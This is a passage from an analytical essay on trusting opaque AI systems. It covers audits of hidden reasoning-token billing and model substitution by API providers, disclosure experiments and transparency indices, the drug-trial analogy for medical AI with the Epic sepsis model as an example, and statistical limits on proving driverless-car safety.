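Businesses that build products on an AI model usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Many models write out steps before giving an answer, and providers charge for this stated reasoning, or chain of thought, even when they hide it from the customer. (Whether it matches what produced the answer is a separate problem.) Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, found that providers often hide more than 90% of the tokens customers pay for. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, describe a request to OpenAI's o4-mini for which the customer was billed for 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 of them hidden.

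Providers have legitimate reasons to hide a model's reasoning text. It is long and full of false starts, and competitors could use it to copy the model. But when it is hidden, customers must trust the provider's report of its length. Customers also cannot easily confirm which model wrote the answer, so a provider could charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to misreport the count.

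Researchers have proposed several audits of the hidden text. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider turns the text into numerical fingerprints and commits itself to the full set. An independent auditor then requests a random sample, checks that it belongs to the set, and tests whether it is relevant to the answer, since a provider might pad the reasoning with filler. The audit caught up to 94.7% of cases where the fabricated text was three times as long as the real reasoning, but 40.1% when only 10% of the text was forged. It also raises some false alarms, which an honest provider may have to answer by revealing the original text, and it requires the provider's cooperation.

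Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate the length of the hidden text from the question and the answer. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of the true length, so any estimate from about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens would count for the o4-mini request. Their best small model was accurate for 88% of general questions and for 58% to 64% of questions in maths, coding and medicine. An overcharge of 20% on one request could easily go unnoticed. Many of the errors cancel out over a large number of requests, and the estimated totals were wrong by about 5% to 17%. This audit also needs the provider's help, because the provider must supply sample data for training.

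*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a third-party audit that is guaranteed to detect misreporting eventually and is unlikely to flag an honest provider. However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can defeat three recent audits because those audits rely on evidence the provider supplies.

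### Checking which model answered

Auditors can test for a substituted model without the provider's help. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which shifts all the scores together. The auditor corrects for that shift, then counts the replies whose scores are still unusual. In trials where a different model answered 10% of requests, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

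In the other three set-ups, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. The audit detected the substitution 33% of the time in one, 42% in another and never in the third. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate the scores, so the audit cannot be used on models that developers keep private.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that does not require the auditor to have a copy of the model. The auditor asks the service for random numbers and compares them with numbers from a trusted source of the same model. This works because the numbers models produce are not truly random, and the pattern differs from model to model. When another model answered 30% of requests, the test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, for pairs of models whose patterns differed enough to test. But it also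 found differences between 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. Those differences came from technical choices, such as storing the model's internal values less precisely to save memory. An unusual result is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions, but it does not prove that the provider cheated.

### Evidence that customers get less than they pay for

Sellers have an incentive to overcharge, and overcharging is hard to detect, but this does not show that any seller does it. Most of the evidence that customers get less than they pay for concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers and found cases of undisclosed model substitution and of charges that differed from the announced prices.

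Unofficial resellers, which sell access to AI models in countries where the developers do not offer it, look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such resellers. They tested 24 models from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when accessed through Google, but what the resellers sold as the same model answered only about 37% correctly. A developer who built a health app on the resold version could pass those errors on to patients who had never heard of the reseller.

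Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues published. Klein and Leffler's condition would predict trouble here, because an anonymous seller that may soon disappear has little future profit to protect.

Resellers can also increase customers' bills by making the model write more than it needs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for this by sending each question twice, once with an added instruction that normally lengthens the answer. The instruction has much less effect if the service is already padding its output. They flagged 7 of 15 third-party services, but stressed that this did not prove deliberate padding, because they could not see how the services were set up.

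None of these audits caught a major developer overcharging its own customers, as reputation theory predicts for companies with so much to lose. But hidden token counts are the part of the bill outsiders are least able to check, so a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for a restaurant whose customers can add up the bill themselves.

### Choosing from ten AI systems

Sellers could also deal with the lemons problem by telling buyers how good their products are. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how much this helps. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for correct answers and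 learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems in the pool were bad. The researchers replaced the pool after every decision but kept the share of bad systems the same. Participants could therefore learn how common bad systems were, but could not find a good one and stick with it.

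Each system had one score for its accuracy in tests and another for the quality of its training data, which represented how well it would work outside those tests. Every bad system had poor data, but a third of them still had a high accuracy score. Some participants saw no scores and some saw only accuracy. A further group of 30, whose pool contained nine bad systems, saw both.

Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. The first two columns of percentages below follow from the design of the experiment. The last column shows what participants did. It combines those who saw no scores with those who saw accuracy scores, because the two groups delegated about equally often.

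| Bad systems in the pool | Chance of a correct answer, system picked at random | Chance of a correct answer, picked from those with high accuracy scores | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

When three systems were bad, most people would have done best to delegate every decision, yet they kept 40% for themselves. When nine were bad, they still delegated a third of their decisions, although delegating left them worse off than relying on their own judgement, even with the accuracy scores. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates hardly improved with practice. This weakens the idea that buyers learn from experience, because participants got immediate and accurate feedback on every decision, while a hospital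 may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

Seeing the accuracy scores did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. With nine bad systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw scores and faced six bad systems did almost as well as those who saw no scores and faced three.

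Those who saw both scores could identify the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers in ten right than people who saw no scores, but still delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident in their own judgement or wanted to stay in control, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

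Defenders of opaque AI can cite these results in their favor. Participants benefited from a single truthful number without knowing how any of the systems worked, and lost money by refusing to rely on a system they knew to be good. But the experiment reduced quality to two scores. A real system for detecting skin cancer might be 90% accurate overall but much worse on dark skin, and neither score would show the difference. The scores were also free and always truthful, and the sellers were imaginary, so the experiment cannot show whether real developers would publish such scores.

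### What developers choose to publish

In theory, good sellers should be eager to disclose. Suppose the owners of the used cars can get a free certificate of quality that nobody can fake. The owners of the $12,000 cars get one first. The cars without certificates are then worth only $6,000 on average, so the owners of the $9,000 cars get one too, and then the owners of the $6,000 cars. Soon only the worst cars have no certificate, and buyers can tell which they are. Economists call this unravelling.

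In practice, voluntary disclosure often stops before every seller has disclosed. Erlei and colleagues review research on food labelling, where makers of healthier products tended to disclose voluntarily and others often did not. When labels became compulsory, customers changed what they bought. But compulsory disclosure can have side effects. Public "report cards" on health care changed which patients providers were willing to treat, because providers can improve their results by avoiding the sickest.

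Unravelling depends on buyers noticing when information is missing, which is difficult with AI. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the five best results, customers may never learn about the other fifteen, and the published results can mislead them even if every number is true. Similarly, a seller whose system has a high accuracy score but poor training data would gain by publishing the score and not mentioning the data.

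The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about how they build and test their models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the inclusion of some companies for the first time. But some companies had clearly become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

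IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may have more power than individual consumers to demand information before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

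Most companies published test results, but none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them and then do badly on new ones, much like the bad systems with high accuracy scores in the experiment.

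## Treatments proved by trials but not explained

Drug companies know more about their products than patients do, and they too would prefer to publish only their best results. Regulators therefore make them test a new drug on patients before selling it. The company does not have to explain how the drug works, as long as patients who take it do better than similar patients who don't. Drug approval is a much better precedent for defenders of opaque AI than cameras are, because medicines can kill, patients often can't judge them by their results, and sometimes even the manufacturer doesn't know why they work.

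### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London set out the argument in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the subject and identified London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. The papers were divided, and neither side gained support over time.

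Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still aren't sure why. Another paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote adds the painkiller acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery to the list.

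London also argues that in medicine, test results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes at work, but doctors know far fewer. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of testing fail there, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.

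Treatments based on some of these theories seriously harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who weren't.

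London concluded that regulators should test each AI system on a specific task and restrict it to that task, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a simpler one will miss more disease.

The critics' favourite example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die and found that the models rated patients with asthma as low risk. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have killed them. London replied that the scores accurately predicted who would die under existing care, which was the question the data could answer,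 and that the mistake would have been to use them for a different decision that nobody had tested. This is a good reply, although Caruana and colleagues spotted the danger only because one of their models was simple enough to read.

### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed a hypothetical choice in a Twitter post of 20 February 2020, quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. A cancer patient can have an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

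Hinton doesn't think the human surgeon can explain very much either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. People can list features if pressed, but he can draw another 2 that has none of them. He argues that radiologists read scans the same way, without knowing exactly how they reach their conclusions.

If the two cure rates are correct, a patient who chooses the human surgeon raises their risk of not being cured from 10% to 20%, and an explanation is rarely worth that added risk.

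The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied, "Let's talk about the 10%." She asked what would follow if the developers had trained the AI surgeon mostly on white men and it kept failing women and Black patients. An average cure rate can certainly conceal a problem like this. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a common type of tumour and 200 a rare one:

| | Common tumour (800 patients) | Rare tumour (200 patients) | Total cured |
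|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| Human surgeon | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| Each group goes to the better surgeon | 760 | 160 | 920 |

A patient with the rare tumour should choose the human, even though the AI surgeon is better on average. But the hospital can work this out without an explanation from the AI surgeon if it records results separately for each type of tumour and has treated enough patients of each type. Crawford's objection is therefore a reason to collect more detailed results, which London would welcome.

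In his question, Hinton also assumes that the 90% figure is accurate. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* warns that the figure might be high partly because easier cases were chosen.

### What a randomised trial establishes

If doctors sent the AI surgeon mainly patients with small tumours, it could cure more people than the human surgeon even if it were worse at surgery. Researchers could correct for this by comparing patients with tumours of the same size. But the two groups might still differ in some way that nobody had measured, such as general fitness.

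In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random. If enough people take part, the two groups will be roughly alike in tumour size, fitness and every other factor, including those nobody has thought of. The treatment is then the only systematic difference between the groups. If one group does better by more than chance could plausibly explain, the treatment is the cause. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the treatment works, so it applies to neural networks as well as drugs.

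A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women has done this for AI in breast screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice in Sweden. For the other half, an AI system rated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest ratings, and one read the rest.

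Screening with AI detected cancer in 80.5% of the women who had it, compared with 73.8% without AI, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The result for cancers diagnosed between screenings was less clear. These were 12% less common with AI (about 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The rate matters because a screening programme can find more cancers without helping anybody, if the extra ones would never have caused symptoms. A definite fall in cancers between screenings would have suggested that AI was catching dangerous tumours earlier. The trial gives reasonable assurance that AI did not appreciably raise the rate of these cancers, but it does not show that AI lowered it.

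Even so, the trial is strong evidence for London's position, because women got better detection from a system whose reasons neither they nor their radiologists could inspect. The Swedish researchers also put a diagnostic tool through a randomised trial larger than most drug trials. This answers the physician David Naylor's argument, made alongside Hinton in *A recipe to save lives*, that most medical AI could not reasonably be tested like drugs because it consisted of diagnostic and predictive tools.

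*The AI/ML Wars* (2022) discusses a 2021 article in *Science* in which Babic and colleagues preferred randomised trials to explanations when AI is put to high-risk uses. They called the explanations that software generates for an opaque model's outputs "fool's gold", because these may not be the model's actual reasons.

### Why the same model can do worse elsewhere

A lithium tablet contains the same substance from one hospital to another and from one year to the next, but an AI model can change whenever its developer retrains it. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) devotes a chapter to systems that keep learning while in use, so that their performance varies over time and between hospitals. A trial of such a system tests a version that may no longer exist when the results are published.

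An unchanged model can still perform differently in a new hospital, because its performance depends on the data it receives there. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that the results of drug trials usually carry over to ordinary practice, but that a model may do much worse "in another hospital in the same city". Its example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the system could not grade.

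The mix of patients can also change what a result means. A model might detect 80% of people with a disease and wrongly raise an alarm for 5% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model would catch 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. In a general clinic where only 10 out of 1,000 have the disease, it would catch 8 and raise about 50 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. Doctors at the general clinic might reasonably start ignoring the model, although its detection and false alarm rates are the same in both clinics.

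### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, relying largely on Epic's own figures.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an "area under the curve" of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of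 them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about seven in eight were false alarms.

Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Epic may be right, but the need for tuning weakens the comparison with medicines, because a hospital can give patients aspirin without first adjusting the drug.

Further evaluations found that the model's performance depended on where and when hospitals used it. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it in nine hospitals in one network and got results ranging from 0.55 to 0.73. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after Covid-19 arrived in 2020, and found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The model was the same, but the hospitals had postponed routine operations and were filling up with very sick people. The University of Michigan's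 hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a more basic problem. Much of the model's apparent skill came from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. The model scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, it did about as well as chance.

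This finding is awkward for London's argument. The sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it secret. One of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Anyone who saw that input listed could have guessed, without testing the model on patients, that it would tend to flag sepsis after doctors had noticed it. According to the news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 to rely less on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

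But the model did help patients in at least one hospital. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for only half of the patients. The patients whose alerts were seen typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. A model that does poorly on accuracy can still be useful if it prompts busy staff to act sooner. London could fairly say that this is why hospitals should run trials, but he would also have to accept that a good result in a Cleveland emergency department did not guarantee one on a ward in Michigan.

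### Whether medicines have the same weakness

London's supporters can reply that medicines don't work equally well everywhere either. Aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare, often fatal condition, in children, and doctors had been using the drug for about eighty years before they established the connection. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) criticises London's analogy, but also points out that drug trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and go out of date quickly. If doctors can cope with those limitations in drug trials, perhaps they can in AI trials too.

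The history of medicines also shows why explanations are useful. Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, works only after a liver enzyme converts it into its active form. Some people inherit a version of the enzyme that barely does this. Because scientists understand the mechanism, doctors can use a genetic test to identify patients who are likely to benefit too little. If an opaque model makes errors with a certain kind of patient, doctors may not see the pattern until it has happened several times.

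Blackman and Veerapen don't think hospitals need explanations to deal with models that fail in new places. They regard such a failure as a fault in the model and its training data, which outsiders can detect if the developer is open about how it built the model. A doctor can check whether people like the patient were well represented in the data. Blackman and Veerapen add that a model can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong. Their solution would have worked for the sepsis model only if Epic had been willing to publish more about it.

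Monitoring can also catch such failures. Doctors regularly measure lithium levels in patients' blood because the dose that works is not far below the dose that poisons. A hospital could similarly compare an AI system's predictions with what later happens to its patients. For sepsis, it would know within days whether the predictions were right, and it could notice a sudden doubling of alerts even sooner. In breast screening, however, a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

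Doctors who work with unexplained technology seem to take a similar view. *Building a house without foundations* reports interviews from 24 countries about AI in intensive care. One doctor expected everybody to be happy with an opaque system until it stopped working or people used it for something it wasn't meant for. Another pointed out that anaesthetists already use monitors that turn a patient's brain activity into a single number by a patented method, although a skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw signal.

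### What a doctor knows when prescribing lithium

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) accepts that nobody can fully explain how lithium works but calls the comparison with AI "inapt". A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why this patient should have it. The patient has unstable moods, and lithium helped people with unstable moods in trials. If the patient differs greatly from the people in those trials, the doctor can take that into account. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan argues that knowing who was in the training data doesn't solve this, because the doctor still can't tell whether, for example, the patient's age affected the recommendation.

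Trials' reliance on averages is another reason to think Chan is right about treatment recommendations. A trial of lithium tests one treatment on many people, but a trial of a system that recommends treatments tests many different recommendations at once and measures how well they worked on average. If the system gives one patient in 5,000 an unusual and dangerous recommendation, the average will hardly change. This objection is weaker against a system that does one narrow job, such as rating mammograms.

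Chan would allow doctors to use opaque AI when they can confirm its suggestion for themselves, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when a patient in a desperate condition has little to lose and consents. The Swedish trial mostly fits the first situation, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. However, the AI also decided which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and nobody checked those decisions individually.

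Doctors may not always check as carefully as Chan hopes. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) warns that because people tend to assume the computer knows best, AI could often have the final say even when the doctor officially has it. Stier does not present this as an empirical finding. A trial can measure part of the problem because it records what happens when real doctors use the system, including when they trust it too much.

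Some medical decisions also require a conversation, however accurate the prediction behind them. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, accepts that accuracy is often sufficient, but gives the example of a patient worried about rare side effects of a Covid-19 vaccine. The patient wants to know what the published risks mean for someone in their position, and the doctor has to be able to explain how researchers arrived at them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a harder case, the decision to stop treatment that no longer seems to help. Families often dispute these decisions because they don't know the real reason for them, and may suspect that the hospital is saving money. A more accurate prediction might justify somewhat less openness, but it would not by itself remove that suspicion.

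### Testing and explaining together

Cinà and colleagues argue that the choice between testing and explaining is a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can demand both. They note that medicine already requires more understanding for some tools than for others. Patients can take a pill at home, but only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to recognise how it can go wrong. They also suggest that developers use explanations before a trial to discard models that rely on medically implausible patterns, because trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs fail them.

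This would probably have exposed the sepsis model's dependence on antibiotic orders. But London's examples suggest some caution, because beta-carotene seemed plausible until researchers tested it. Explanations can help developers decide which models to put through a trial, but a convincing explanation is a poor reason to skip the trial.

London wanted hospitals to compare each AI system with standard care, using outcomes that matter to patients, before putting it into use, but many AI products are used without such a trial. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials for new drugs but does not require makers to test most AI-enabled medical devices on patients. Makers can instead cite an earlier device that the agency authorised, even if that device contained no AI.

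Reuters also cites a review by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. In 43% of cases, the recall came less than a year after authorisation. A recall doesn't prove that the AI was at fault, since a device can have other defects. But the example of lithium offers little reassurance to a patient whose surgeon uses an untested device, because doctors prescribe lithium on the basis of trials that showed it works.

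## What testing can and cannot show

Researchers can run a trial of an AI system without knowing how it works, but they will learn little about harms too rare to occur during the trial. If a surgeon has done an operation 50 times and nobody has died, the operation may be very safe, or it may kill one patient in 30 and the surgeon has been lucky.

### The rule of three

Statisticians can calculate how high the risk could still be after a clean record. Call the chance of failure in each trial p, and assume that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of success in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

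(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a death divide 3 by the number of operations to get a 95% upper bound on the death rate. For 50 operations, the bound is 6%. If the true death rate were higher than that, 50 operations in a row without a death would happen less than 5% of the time. The real risk may be far lower, but 50 operations are too few to show it.

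This calculation, like a randomised trial, works for opaque systems, but it can require too many tests to be practical. To show that a product causes a certain harm no more than once in a billion uses, its developer would need three billion tests without a failure, which would take about 95 years at one test per second. A developer that stopped after a million tests without a failure could rule out only failure rates above 3 in a million, and at that rate a billion uses would cause 3,000 harms.

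### How far a driverless car must travel

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

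Injuries are far more common than deaths, so measuring injury rates takes far less driving. The table shows the distance needed for each. The second row assumes the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers and shows how far they must drive for an 80% chance of proving it.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
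| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, which is optimistic because a large enough fleet will eventually kill somebody. A single death would raise the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

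Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would also need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot schemes. Even with that evidence, they thought some uncertainty would remain when the cars went into public use. A carmaker may have to put its cars on public roads to find out how often they kill, whereas a drug company can finish its trials before it sells the drug.

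Far fewer miles are needed if the cars are much safer than people. If Kalra and Paddock had assumed 80% fewer deaths instead of 20%, about 580 million miles would have been enough. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 6.3 deaths, with a 5% chance of two or fewer. The safer cars would average about 1.3, with an 87% chance of two or fewer.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has covered almost half of that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,024 for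 human drivers, and about 3 of the serious crashes, compared with an expected 58.

Waymo must tell the government about every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while about 32% of injury crashes between ordinary drivers never reach the police. To make the comparison fair, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for the missing crashes. It also leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. The allowance for missing crashes is perhaps the easiest of these choices to question, but without it the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

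Waymo has an interest in these figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

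The percentages need some qualification. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat that average without being safe. But no plausible correction would remove a gap of this size. A passenger who wants to avoid injury on a city street in Phoenix has good evidence for choosing a Waymo, and doesn't need to know anything about its software.

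### Why deaths take longer to count

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars also kill fewer people. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. On streets in the same cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash.) At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and in none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

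Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the full 271.3 million miles. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so chance could easily move a count of six up or down by two or three. The expected count of 1,024 injury crashes would typically vary by about 32, or 3%, so chance could not explain a drop to 183.

Adding one doubtful death to a total of two or three could change the conclusion, whereas one more injury crash would make no difference to Waymo's 82%. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports such a death in Dallas in August 2026. The police said another car had hit the man first, but a researcher who counts every crash regardless of fault would probably include it.

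Defenders of driverless cars can reasonably argue that a car that avoids 95% of serious crashes is very likely to avoid most fatal ones too. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause many deaths, and Waymo designed its cars to avoid all three. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because driverless cars can also fail in ways that human drivers don't. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

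### What engineers know before the test

That argument relies on knowledge of how the cars work. The rule of three ignores this knowledge and considers only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in it from the start. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends that statisticians use everything they know.

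A new car might have either a sound design, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or a bad one, with 2. A sound car would drive 100 million miles without killing anyone 82% of the time, and a bad one 14% of the time. If the car does so, engineers who were 90% confident that the design was sound should become 98% confident, while those who were 10% confident should become only 40% confident and would be unwise to sell the car.

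Opacity therefore makes it harder to establish safety by testing. People who understand a product can start with well-founded confidence that it is safe and need fewer tests to confirm it. If nobody can say why a system should be safe, its developer needs more test results to reach the same confidence, and for very rare harms it may never collect enough.

### Software that changes and fixes that fail

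These calculations also assume that the tests resemble future use. The product and the conditions in which people use it must stay the same, failures must be independent of one another, and the product must behave the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. A sealed box of aspirin meets these requirements fairly well, but AI systems often don't.

Waymo's cars change from year to year. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. The cars can also get help from remote staff, so their safety record depends partly on people whose numbers and training may change.

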